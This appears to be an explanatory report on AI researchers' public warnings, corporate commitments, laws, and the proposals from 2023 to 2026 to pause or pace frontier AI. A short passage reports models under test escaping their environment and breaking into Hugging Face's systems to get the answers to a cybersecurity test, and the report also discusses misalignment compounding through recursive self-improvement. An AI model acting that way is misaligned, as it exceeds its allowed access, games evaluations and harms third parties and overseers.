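# AI researchers' public warnings, binding policy and proposals to pause frontier AI

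## Warnings, commitments, binding rules and pauses: the basic distinctions

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, do most of that work. Since 2023, some of the best-known scientists in the field have publicly warned that the technology could lead to catastrophe. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of these companies signed a statement about the risk of losing control of AI. Companies have made promises, legislatures have passed some laws, and people on every side talk about slowing down, but they often mean different things by it.

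### What the warnings are about

A company makes a model such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude by training it. Engineers set up a program with billions of adjustable numbers and feed it enormous amounts of text and other data, while an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers to improve the program's predictions. Further rounds reward the model for completing tasks, such as fixing a bug. Frontier training is this process at the largest scale a company can afford, in data centers full of specialized chips. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, divides the human work involved into engineering (writing the code, running the infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting the results, deciding what to try next).

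Nobody writes a finished model's behavior line by line, so nobody can read off what it will do. Misalignment is a gap between what the developers intended and what the system does or pursues. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that this gap may stay hidden until the system gets more autonomy or ability. Xerxes, who works on alignment (the effort to prevent such gaps) at Google DeepMind, described the difficulty this creates for testing: "We cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters."

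Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the work of designing and training their successors, so that progress may accelerate. Favaro and Clark write that Anthropic has not reached this point, but they report that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase. Anthropic also regularly tests how much faster Claude can make a small training program run. Claude's average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

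AI models' research judgment lags behind their other abilities. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked models for a better next step. Another model judged the best model's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. On 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

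In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of the speedup likely comes from AI's help with the research.

Recursive self-improvement could amplify misalignment. A system with slightly flawed aims could design a successor that inherits the flaw or makes it worse, and each generation would arrive sooner than the last, leaving people less time to notice. Favaro and Clark describe the rare faults of today's models compounding in this way until humans lose control. Anthropic's engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it, so human checking is already the slow step. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the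 nonprofit Evitable, told Nolan that it would be "insane to do recursive self-improvement and fully hand over the controls" unless the system was clearly aligned.

Favaro and Clark acknowledge that well-aligned models might find safety methods that people have missed. They also say progress might stall for lack of chips, electricity or a new idea, though they think a stall is unlikely.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had left their closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for others, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The models were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI was giving them. Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own testing.

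Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says he wants to slow down because of this incident and the start of recursive self-improvement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) concedes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. He fears the same degree of misalignment in more capable systems, which he thinks could be six to twelve months away.

### Warning, ask, commitment, rule

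A warning is a public statement that a technology carries a serious risk, and by itself it obliges nobody to act. The standard example is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which ranks the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war in 22 words. According to the nonprofit's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), it was released on May 30, 2023, with the signatures of the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and of the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The statement names no addressee and proposes no action. The organizers wanted to make it easier to voice such fears and to let experts see how many others shared them. By that measure, a warning can succeed without changing anyone's conduct.

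An ask is the action a statement requests and the party it asks to take that action. Two months before the extinction statement, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. An ask binds no one either, but outsiders can check whether the named party did what was requested.

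A voluntary commitment is a promise about the speaker's own conduct, or their company's, that no court or regulator enforces. In September 2026 Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to its own staff's. A month later Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work. The company still decided how much the public would see. It redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its November assessment, though METR was free to disclose the redactions and publish its overall conclusions.

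A binding rule is an obligation in law or treaty, with a body that can check compliance and impose a penalty. One example is the AI safety legislation that California Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025, as the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* reported. Under that law, SB 53, the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties against large frontier developers.

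A conditional commitment is a promise that takes effect only if a stated condition holds. For example, Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This condition depends on verification, the means by which outsiders can check that someone is keeping a promise or obeying a rule. Without it, a company cannot know whether its condition has been met.

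A single text can mix all of these, which is one reason people disagree about what a given statement amounts to. Amodei's September essay contains a warning (about swarms of misaligned agents), a commitment (the evaluators) and an ask (that governments require the same of his competitors). His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlines legislation, including "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. That outline would be a binding rule if a legislature enacted it. In the essay it is another ask, alongside some steps that Anthropic says it has taken voluntarily.

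### Pause, pacing, slowdown and ban

A pause, or moratorium, is a halt to a defined activity for a set time or until a stated condition is met. Its scope matters as much as its length. The 2023 letter covered only the training of models above a certain level, and the Future of Life Institute said it was not proposing a pause on AI development in general. Under the letter's terms, a lab could have kept selling GPT-4, studying it and making it safer.

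Pacing means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier development without halting it. Amodei says he does not want to stop model training or technical progress. He wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so. In November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but also argued for slowing down, which is consistent if one distinguishes pacing from pausing.

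"Slowdown" is the loosest of these words because it describes a result, whatever the cause. Pacing would produce a slowdown, but so would an unplanned shortage of chips or electricity. A call for pacing also doesn't mean that development has slowed. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported both METR's finding of a doubled development speed and Amodei's own appeals.

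A superintelligence ban prohibits building AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all tasks, and leaves other AI work alone. The Future of Life Institute launched a call for one in October 2025. Its signers want the ban to last until there is broad scientific consensus that the work can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support, according to *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). The ban would forbid a product that does not yet exist, whereas a pause on training stops work that companies are already doing.

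The closer labs are to building superintelligence, the less a ban on it differs in practice from a pause on frontier work. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, wrote in July 2026 that frontier labs were "very close" to AI that surpasses the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. If Zhao is right, a ban would soon stop much the same training runs as a pause.

News reports blur these distinctions. On the day of the 2025 launch, Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) used the word "ban", while The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) used both "halt" and "pause" for the same text. The signers also disagree on what to call it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who signed the proposal, said, "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense."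 He sees it as a demand for adequate safety measures before anyone builds superintelligence. That fairly describes the purpose, but the text does call for a "prohibition", and a developer who could not meet the conditions would have to stop.

The employees' statement of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. It did not ask anyone to use those tools yet. The Decoder accurately reported it as a request for the ability to brake, but Axios covered it under the headline *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

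The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks so many people signed because the request was narrow, and they could support it without believing that the time to slow down had come. The signers' comments support this. Dean Ball of OpenAI said he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, only that there should be a plan for one. Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, thought the world might soon and urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. The signatures therefore shouldn't be counted as support for a pause or opposition to one.

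### Who is speaking

The same statement commits people to different things depending on where they work. Dawn Song, for example, signed the 2023 extinction statement as a professor at Berkeley and the 2026 statement as a vice president for AI research at Meta. Anca Dragan also signed the first as a Berkeley professor, and signed the second as Google's vice president for AI safety and alignment. Their new positions changed what they could do about their worry, though the worry itself may not have changed much in three years.

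Academics such as Hinton, Bengio and Russell don't run frontier training. They can decide what they work on, whom they advise and what they sign. When a professor calls for a pause, other people have to carry it out, so it makes little sense to fault the professor for failing to stop a training run.

Employees of AI companies can make commitments about their own work, but they cannot commit the company. They can decline a project, argue inside the firm, or leave. The personal comments published with *Pacing the Frontier* carry a notice that they do not necessarily represent any company's views. If enough staff refused a certain kind of work, management would have to respond, but the July signers did not promise to refuse any work.

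The signatories were also a small minority of their companies' staff. Andrew Trask compared the early signatures with staff numbers from LinkedIn, in a count that Mowshowitz reproduces, and found that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed. Senior people signed at a much higher rate, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

A company's leader can commit the company, but a chief executive's signature on a petition is not a corporate commitment. Amodei signed in July, and Anthropic's commitment on evaluators came in September. A leader also cannot commit other companies. Amodei could open Anthropic to METR on his own authority, but he cannot limit how fast OpenAI trains its next model. He notes that some agreements among competitors would be legally difficult without government support.

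Researchers who have resigned no longer have any say over what their company does, but they can describe what they saw, and listeners know they gave up a job before speaking. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of work on training models there and at OpenAI, and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, a safety lead at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him while still employed there, and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

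## What the public statements say and whom they ask to act

Most of the famous signatures in this debate are on six public statements from 2023 to 2026. The statements range from a call for an immediate halt in training to no request for specific action. The signatories made no promises about their own conduct in any of the six.

### Two statements in the spring of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, made the first and most concrete of the six requests. It called on all AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not. The pause was meant to be "public and verifiable" and to include every key developer. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit.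 The protocols would be strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

The end of this pause is much vaguer than its beginning. Six months was a minimum, and the letter doesn't say what should happen if the protocols aren't ready by then. It does say that labs should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be good and the risks manageable. On a strict reading, that principle could prolong the pause indefinitely. In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the staff conceded that the coordination they wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". To clarify "more powerful than GPT-4", they suggested a cap on the amount of computation in a training run, which most researchers regard as a fair proxy for a system's power, but they gave no number.

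Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the letter in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits. The other signatories first heard of it when they were asked to sign. Within about ten days, the institute counted more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors among the signatories, and the letter now has 31,810 signatures. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed early. Some early signatures were fake because the letter leaked before the institute was ready to check them.

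Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*. David Krueger had suggested a single sentence instead of a letter to draw wider agreement, and it worked. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed, though none of them had signed the pause letter, which Altman thought lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". The listed signatories also include Microsoft's chief technology officer, a sitting US congressman, and AI scientists from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact.

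All these people agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", but they did not have to agree on who should prioritize it or what anyone should give up for it.

### More detail in 2024, more names in 2025

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; final version in *Science*, May 2024) is more detailed than a petition and makes separate requests of companies, public funders and governments. It asks large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. It asks companies to say in advance which safety measures they would take if their systems showed particular dangerous abilities. It asks governments to be ready to halt development if necessary, and to prepare rules that tighten automatically as AI reaches set levels of capability. It is the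 only one of the six texts with triggers of that kind. The paper has 25 authors, including three from Tsinghua, and nearly all of them gave a university or research institute as their affiliation.

Organizers from the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. The call addresses only governments, urging them to reach an international agreement on red lines, "with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. It is the only one of the six statements with a calendar deadline. The organizers define a red line as a specific prohibition on a use or behavior of AI that is too dangerous to permit under any circumstances.

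The call itself contains no red lines. The organizers give examples in a list of questions and answers, such as a ban on handing nuclear launch authority to an AI system, but add that the campaign does not endorse any specific one. They left the lines out deliberately, because even the core team was unsure how to word them and feared that including one would make the project fail. As a result, a government could not tell from the text what it would have to forbid. Without the lines, the call is close to a request for good international AI regulation by a certain date, which few people would oppose.

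When the call launched, the OECD reported that more than 200 prominent individuals and 50 organizations supported it. The organizers now count more than 300 individuals and 90 organizations. The individuals include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, and the organizations include the Chinese AI developer Z.ai. Endorsing enforceable limits goes a little further than expressing concern in public, but Z.ai did not have to name a limit that it would observe before an agreement existed.

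In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in", as quoted by Hardin. The signatories did not say who should enact the ban or who would decide that the two conditions had been met. The second condition requires public support for *building* superintelligence, not for the ban. According to Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the institute's own polling found 64% agreement with the statement and 5% support for the status quo. If that is roughly right, the second condition is far from being met.

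This call has drawn by far the most signatures, 134,015 by the Future of Life Institute's count. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and public figures from the left and the right.

### The employees' statement of July 2026

*Pacing the Frontier*, signed only by employees of frontier AI companies, contains two short paragraphs of reasoning and one request. The signatories say that AI could "help create a dramatically better future". They also say that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. They argue that society "may need the option to buy time", but that every company and country is under pressure not to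 slow down alone, and nobody has the technical or governance tools to slow the whole frontier together.

The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Somebody else would later decide whether to use them, so the request is several steps short of an actual slowdown. It includes no deadline, budget or criteria for using the tools.

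| Statement | Request | Addressed to | Time limit or condition | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI labs, then governments | At least six months | 31,810 |
| *Statement on AI Risk*, May 2023 | Make extinction risk a global priority | Nobody named | None | Hundreds of experts and public figures |
| *Science* paper, May 2024 | A third of AI research budgets for safety; rules that tighten with capability | Companies, funders, governments | Set levels of capability | 25 authors |
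| Red lines call, September 2025 | Agree on enforceable prohibitions, left unspecified | Governments | End of 2026 | Over 300 people, over 90 organizations |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Prohibit the development of superintelligence | Nobody named | Until scientific consensus and public support | 134,015 |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Support an international effort to develop tools for pacing | US government | None | 1,386 employees |

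Like Axios, ABC7 blurred the request. Its CNN wire story, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), said the staff were urging the government to slow AI development. By contrast, Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026) said, "It is not a call to stop."

Stan counted 1,134 signatures at the launch on July 28. The statement's page showed 1,171 the next day, Mowshowitz reported 1,224 soon afterwards, and by September 19 the number had reached 1,386. About 90 people joined within a day or so, and only about 160 more over the following seven weeks. By September the names at the top of the list included Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Mowshowitz noted the absence of Musk's xAI, by then part of SpaceX.

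OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. OpenAI said it expects that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and that it hopes to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic said the statement fitted its own research on recursive self-improvement. Neither endorsement included a promise about the company's own training runs.

The share of each company's workforce that signed is hard to establish. Andrew Trask calculated the percentages that Mowshowitz reproduces. On the evening of the launch, he searched the statement's web page for each company's name, counted the matches, and divided by the company's number of employees on LinkedIn.

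| Company | Staff on LinkedIn | Matches on the page | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,567 | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 10,473 | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google / DeepMind | 10,219 | 199 | 1.9% |
| All three | 26,259 | 1,095 | about 4% |

The numerator and denominator are both rough. A text search can count a person twice, since anyone who left a comment appears again with their employer's name. LinkedIn profiles are self-reported, so the staff counts may include former employees, and they miss employees who never had a profile. The counts also include people in sales, law and recruiting as well as those who train models. If only half of Anthropic's listed staff did technical work, and every signatory belonged to that half, the share among technical staff would be nearly 20%.

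Google's figure is the least reliable. Google employs well over 100,000 people, so the denominator of 10,219 must cover only DeepMind or some other part of the company. Several signatories give their employer simply as "Google", and some of them may not belong to that part. The decimals would change after all these corrections, but the ranking of the companies would probably stay the same, because Anthropic's share is about three times OpenAI's and five times Google's.

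### Specific wording against the number of signatures

Organizers who want a statement to have an effect must decide how specific to make its request. If the request is specific, the addressee knows what to do and outsiders can check whether it was done. But every added detail gives somebody a reason not to sign.

The signature totals alone don't show this trade-off, because the statements had different rules about who could sign. The call to prohibit superintelligence is far more drastic than the July request and has almost a hundred times as many signatures, but anyone can sign it, while only employees of frontier companies could sign the July request. The 2023 extinction statement was open only to experts and notable figures. People seem less likely to sign a specific demand if they would have to carry it out. The two statements of spring 2023 are the best comparison, since they appeared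 within ten weeks of each other. The heads of the three leading labs didn't sign the first, which called on labs to stop, but they did sign the extinction statement, which didn't call for any specific action.

Mowshowitz defends the July wording. He praises its narrow request and the choice of "pace", which carried less baggage than "pause", "slowdown" or "shutdown". He also praises the drafters for not spelling out the full scale of the threat, so that people could sign without accepting any particular estimate of it. He would have been more explicit about extinction himself, but he thinks the drafters could not have said more without losing signatories.

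Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop the race to superintelligence, went through the text clause by clause and called it "decent by the standards of 2024". He objected most strongly to the opening, which describes a better future that "is not guaranteed". In his view, experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% chance or a more than 90% chance of destroying civilization. He argued that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would begin a joint statement by praising the improved commute. Mowshowitz also found the opening the softest sentence in the text.

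Soares called the next passage, on capabilities advancing faster than control, "Solid!" He disliked the phrase "To realize AI's potential" because he thought it presented the technology as a good thing that needs a little extra care. Mowshowitz found this criticism too harsh, though he would have preferred "potential upside".

Soares and Mowshowitz disagree about the phrase "emerging risks". Soares considered it evasive because a reader may take it to mean incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, while many signatories have in mind machines that outcompete humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase is "maximally ambiguous on purpose" but thought the drafters were right to leave it that way.

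They also differ over "security measures" and "oversight". Soares doubts that either would help once recursive self-improvement is really under way, and fears that the words make the problem sound manageable by ordinary means. Mowshowitz answers that such measures are necessary even if they are insufficient, and that people have to agree on them first.

Soares suggested saying instead that society may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". He argued that the signatories could have been blunt, since the sentence already contained "may". Mowshowitz strongly preferred this version on the merits, but thought that many fewer people would have signed a statement with the word "stop" in it.

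He was probably right about that. An OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy called the July text the first letter of its kind that seemed "meaningfully reasonable", and added, "I'm not in favor of stopping." That person probably wouldn't have signed Soares's sentence. But this is only one example, and nobody tested the stronger wording on the people who signed the weaker one, so it isn't known how many would have dropped out.

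Soares and Mowshowitz largely agree about the danger but judge the statement by different standards. Soares judges it as a description of the danger, and it is too mild for what many signatories believe. Mowshowitz judges it as a way to get rival companies' staff to make one request together, which it did. But its ambiguity is a lasting problem for officials, who cannot tell from "emerging risks" whether the signatories want better cybersecurity or protection against human extinction. These would require very different tools. The policy analyst Tim Fist similarly complained that the text neither specifies what an intervention would look like nor offers evidence that would persuade lawmakers. Mowshowitz replied that including either would have been a serious mistake. He may be right, but someone else would then have to supply both before a government could act.

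### Why people sign

The best evidence about signatories' motives concerns the pause letter. In the weeks after its release, two MIT students asked early signatories why they had signed. They emailed 143 people, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people for *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023).

Almost none of the signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, did not believe that anybody who signed "would actually expect a six-month pause". Some still liked the idea, including Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience and thought a pause would be "a particularly wise decision". The computer scientist Moshe Vardi, who also signed, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, another signatory, thought both the request and the reasons were wrong, and one anonymous signatory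 hadn't read it all. Most signatories did not share the more apocalyptic fears in the letter and worried more about misinformation, fraud and lost jobs.

The signatories agreed that AI was moving too fast and that someone ought to say so publicly. Struckman and Kupiec found that they were addressing three audiences. Some hoped to help the developers, whom they saw as trapped by competition. Reiner thought the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious". Others wanted to reach regulators. "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will," said Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics. Many also wanted the public to pay attention. Joe Kwon, a researcher, would have been happy with that side effect "even if the moratorium failed".

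Two people who signed the call for a six-month pause held very different policy views. James Koppel, a software researcher, thought nobody should build anything more powerful than GPT-4 at all, and that even a 1% chance of human extinction would be reason enough to refrain. Perilli did not want OpenAI or any other company to stop its work, but asked for the power to inspect training data and methods.

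This was a course paper with a small sample, mainly early signatories with public email addresses and people connected with MIT. Only about a quarter of those approached contributed, and people with reservations may have been more eager to explain themselves, so the sample can't be used to estimate what share of the 31,810 signatories wanted the pause. The paper does show that some quite eminent people will sign a request they don't want granted if they like its direction and expect it to attract attention.

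No comparable interviews exist for the July 2026 signatories, but 100 of them, about 7%, published comments. These commenters seem to want what they literally asked for more than the 2023 interviewees did, which makes sense because they asked for much less. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called having the option to change pace "obviously good". Jason Wolfe of OpenAI thought it urgent to start building the capacity, even if nobody ever needs it. Sutskever agreed that AI's future power will require such measures, but supported them only if countries adopt them together and implement them well, since "a bad implementation can make things worse".

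The signatories make the same request but differ in their other views. Leo Gao of OpenAI believes that "we must coordinate to slow down the race" in order to survive. Viemccoy promises to fight any pause that risks becoming permanent. Wolfe would start with more openness from AI companies about frontier training and how they use their models internally.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave another kind of reason for signing, saying that the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination". A belief is common knowledge when everyone in a group holds it, knows that the others hold it, and knows that the others know this too. An engineer who privately favors a slowdown may keep quiet because they assume colleagues at rival labs would object, and those colleagues may be quiet for the same reason. A public list of names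 can end this silence even if the government ignores the request. The organizers of the 2023 extinction statement and the 2025 superintelligence statement also said they aimed to create common knowledge.

Schulman went further than the text he had signed. He wanted the labs to start designing the coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the US government got involved.

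## The argument that a warning without a commitment is empty

The people who signed the six statements made no promises about their own work, and critics have objected to this since 2023. They usually present the objection as one accusation, but it combines four: the speaker is insincere, the warning gives nobody anything to do, it benefits the speaker, and it takes the place of action. These need separate answers, because a sincere warning can still be useless, and a warning that benefits the speaker can still be true.

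### "They would stop if they believed it"

The insincerity charge is that the heads of the AI companies don't believe their work might kill everybody, because anyone who believed that would stop, and they have not stopped.

Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation and a former Google researcher, came close to this argument when the extinction statement appeared. She said in Fast Company's *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI?* that "we'll know it isn't just theater when they quit their jobs" and unplug the data centers. She added that the signatories included some of the few people who could redirect the work, and compared them to a US president asking whether someone would please issue an executive order. In 2025 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called Dario Amodei "intellectually dishonest" for warning about advanced AI while building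 it, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*.

The premise that a believer would stop is weak, because people often fail to do what they believe they ought to do. Many doctors kept smoking after accepting that it causes cancer. A believer may also have a reason to continue, usually that no company can stop the race alone.

Surveys offer some evidence of what AI researchers believe that doesn't depend on their conduct. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts. The typical machine learning researcher surveyed gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was about losing control of advanced systems. Only about 17% of the researchers contacted took part, so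 worried researchers may be overrepresented. But marketing is an unlikely motive for their answers, since a questionnaire is a poor way to advertise a product.

Some people also held these views before they had a company to promote. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in 2019 and wrote a long report there on existential risk from AI, years before he took a job at Anthropic. Sam Altman wrote in early 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. His statement is weaker evidence, because later that year he founded a company to deal with the threat.

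Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, makes a version of the argument that doesn't assume anyone is lying. In a June 2026 essay for the *New York Times*, *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*, he argues that if the companies believe their products could wreck the economy or wipe out humanity, they must stop at once and lobby to make other companies stop. If they don't believe it, he writes, they are "laundering the anxiety of millions" for the benefit of a few shareholders. He calls both options monstrous.

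Anyone who replies that the companies mean what they say accepts the first half of that dilemma. That leaves a moral disagreement about whether it can be right to build something dangerous in the hope of building it more safely than someone else would. Newport thinks it can't, and points to the American biotech industry of the 1990s, which he says lobbied for limits on genetic engineering instead of rushing to clone humans before China could. Someone who judges actions by their results would first want to know whether having a cautious company in the race lowers the total risk. Nobody has measured that, so the disagreement is likely to last.

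### "It gives nobody anything to do"

This charge assumes that a public warning is worth making only if its audience can act on it. Critics add that these warnings describe neither a mechanism nor a remedy and so produce only fear.

Writing for Gizmodo in 2023, a professor of AI who had met many of the extinction statement's signatories thought they meant well but complained that they had given "no tangible scenario" for extinction. Urs Gasser (2023), who holds the chair of public policy at the Technical University of Munich, objected to the pause letter. Congress was in gridlock over AI, and he thought the letter's prominent signatories would help more by pressing US legislators to act than by calling for a pause.

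The extinction statement is hard for ministers to act on because people with different views of the risk can sign it, as two of its signatories show. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone by default, told Fast Company that the sentence sounds true both to people like him and to people who think the problem is more or less under control. He called it "a tent large enough to include me". The security expert Bruce Schneier writes in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he read the statement as a comparison of effort, and reasoned that society could surely spend as much effort on AI as on future pandemics, "a really low bar". He conceded afterwards that he should have focused on the word "extinction".

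The statement was deliberately vague. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, told the *New York Times* that the organizers had not wanted to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", a remark reprinted in CJR's *Q&A* (2023) with the editor John Mecklin. But the Center's *AI Safety Newsletter #9*, sent soon after the statement, reported the group's support for proposals from the AI ethics community, such as making developers legally liable for harm and letting humans override automated decisions.

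The charge also assumes too much. A warning can prompt others to investigate, just as a smoke alarm gets people out of bed to look for a fire without telling them where it is. But someone still has to investigate, and a legislator who has heard only the warning has no rule to vote on.

### "It pays to frighten people"

According to the self-interest charge, the public should disregard the warning because it brings the speaker money or power, and people tend to say what benefits them. Critics have suggested several ways a warning might benefit the speaker.

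The most common suggestion is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it and uses them to keep out competitors. Tech Newsday's *Meta's chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023) reported that in October 2023 LeCun accused Altman, Demis Hassabis and Amodei of attempting this through "fear-mongering" and "massive corporate lobbying". He feared that a few companies would end up controlling AI.

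LeCun repeated the accusation after Anthropic described a cyberattack that AI had carried out with little human oversight and a US senator called for tougher rules in response. In The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*, he objected to what he considered questionable studies that served to shut out open-source rivals. Belshaw's *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026) summarizes his 2026 speech at a United Nations open-source event in much the same terms.

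David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, called Anthropic's conduct "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). By August 2026, Fortune (2026) had explained that, in Sacks's view, fear persuades the government to pass rules so strict that only Anthropic can easily comply, and these rules eliminate startups and open-source models.

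LeCun and Sacks fear that AI companies want strict laws, whereas Joanna Bryson, an AI ethics scholar at the Hertie School in Berlin, suspected the companies of holding off the laws that were actually on their way. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, quotes a 2023 post in which Bryson called the extinction statement "openly regulatory interference". The post was about how asking for regulation can disrupt it. That spring, Fast Company noted, Altman proposed to the US Senate that the government license AI developers, and also threatened to withdraw OpenAI's services from the European Union if it overregulated AI. A company could seek strict laws in one jurisdiction and try to hold off laws in another, but a critic has to decide which of these a particular warning is supposed to achieve.

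Others think the warnings are advertising. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the extinction statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared it to a man shouting "hold me back!" before a fight he doesn't want to start, though he told the magazine that most of the signatories "mean well". Newport adds two other motives, attracting engineers and the coming share sales. Nolan reported in September 2026 that Anthropic might list at nearly $2 trillion and that OpenAI was aiming for more than $1 trillion.

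The benefit is partly real. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) pointed out that labs with closed models stand to gain from scrutiny of open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. Amodei argues that a developer cannot withdraw or repair such a model after releasing it. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), he has "never advocated" a ban on such models. But LeCun's fear doesn't depend on a ban, since milder rules could also favor companies with big legal departments. TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* argued that this could happen without anyone planning it.

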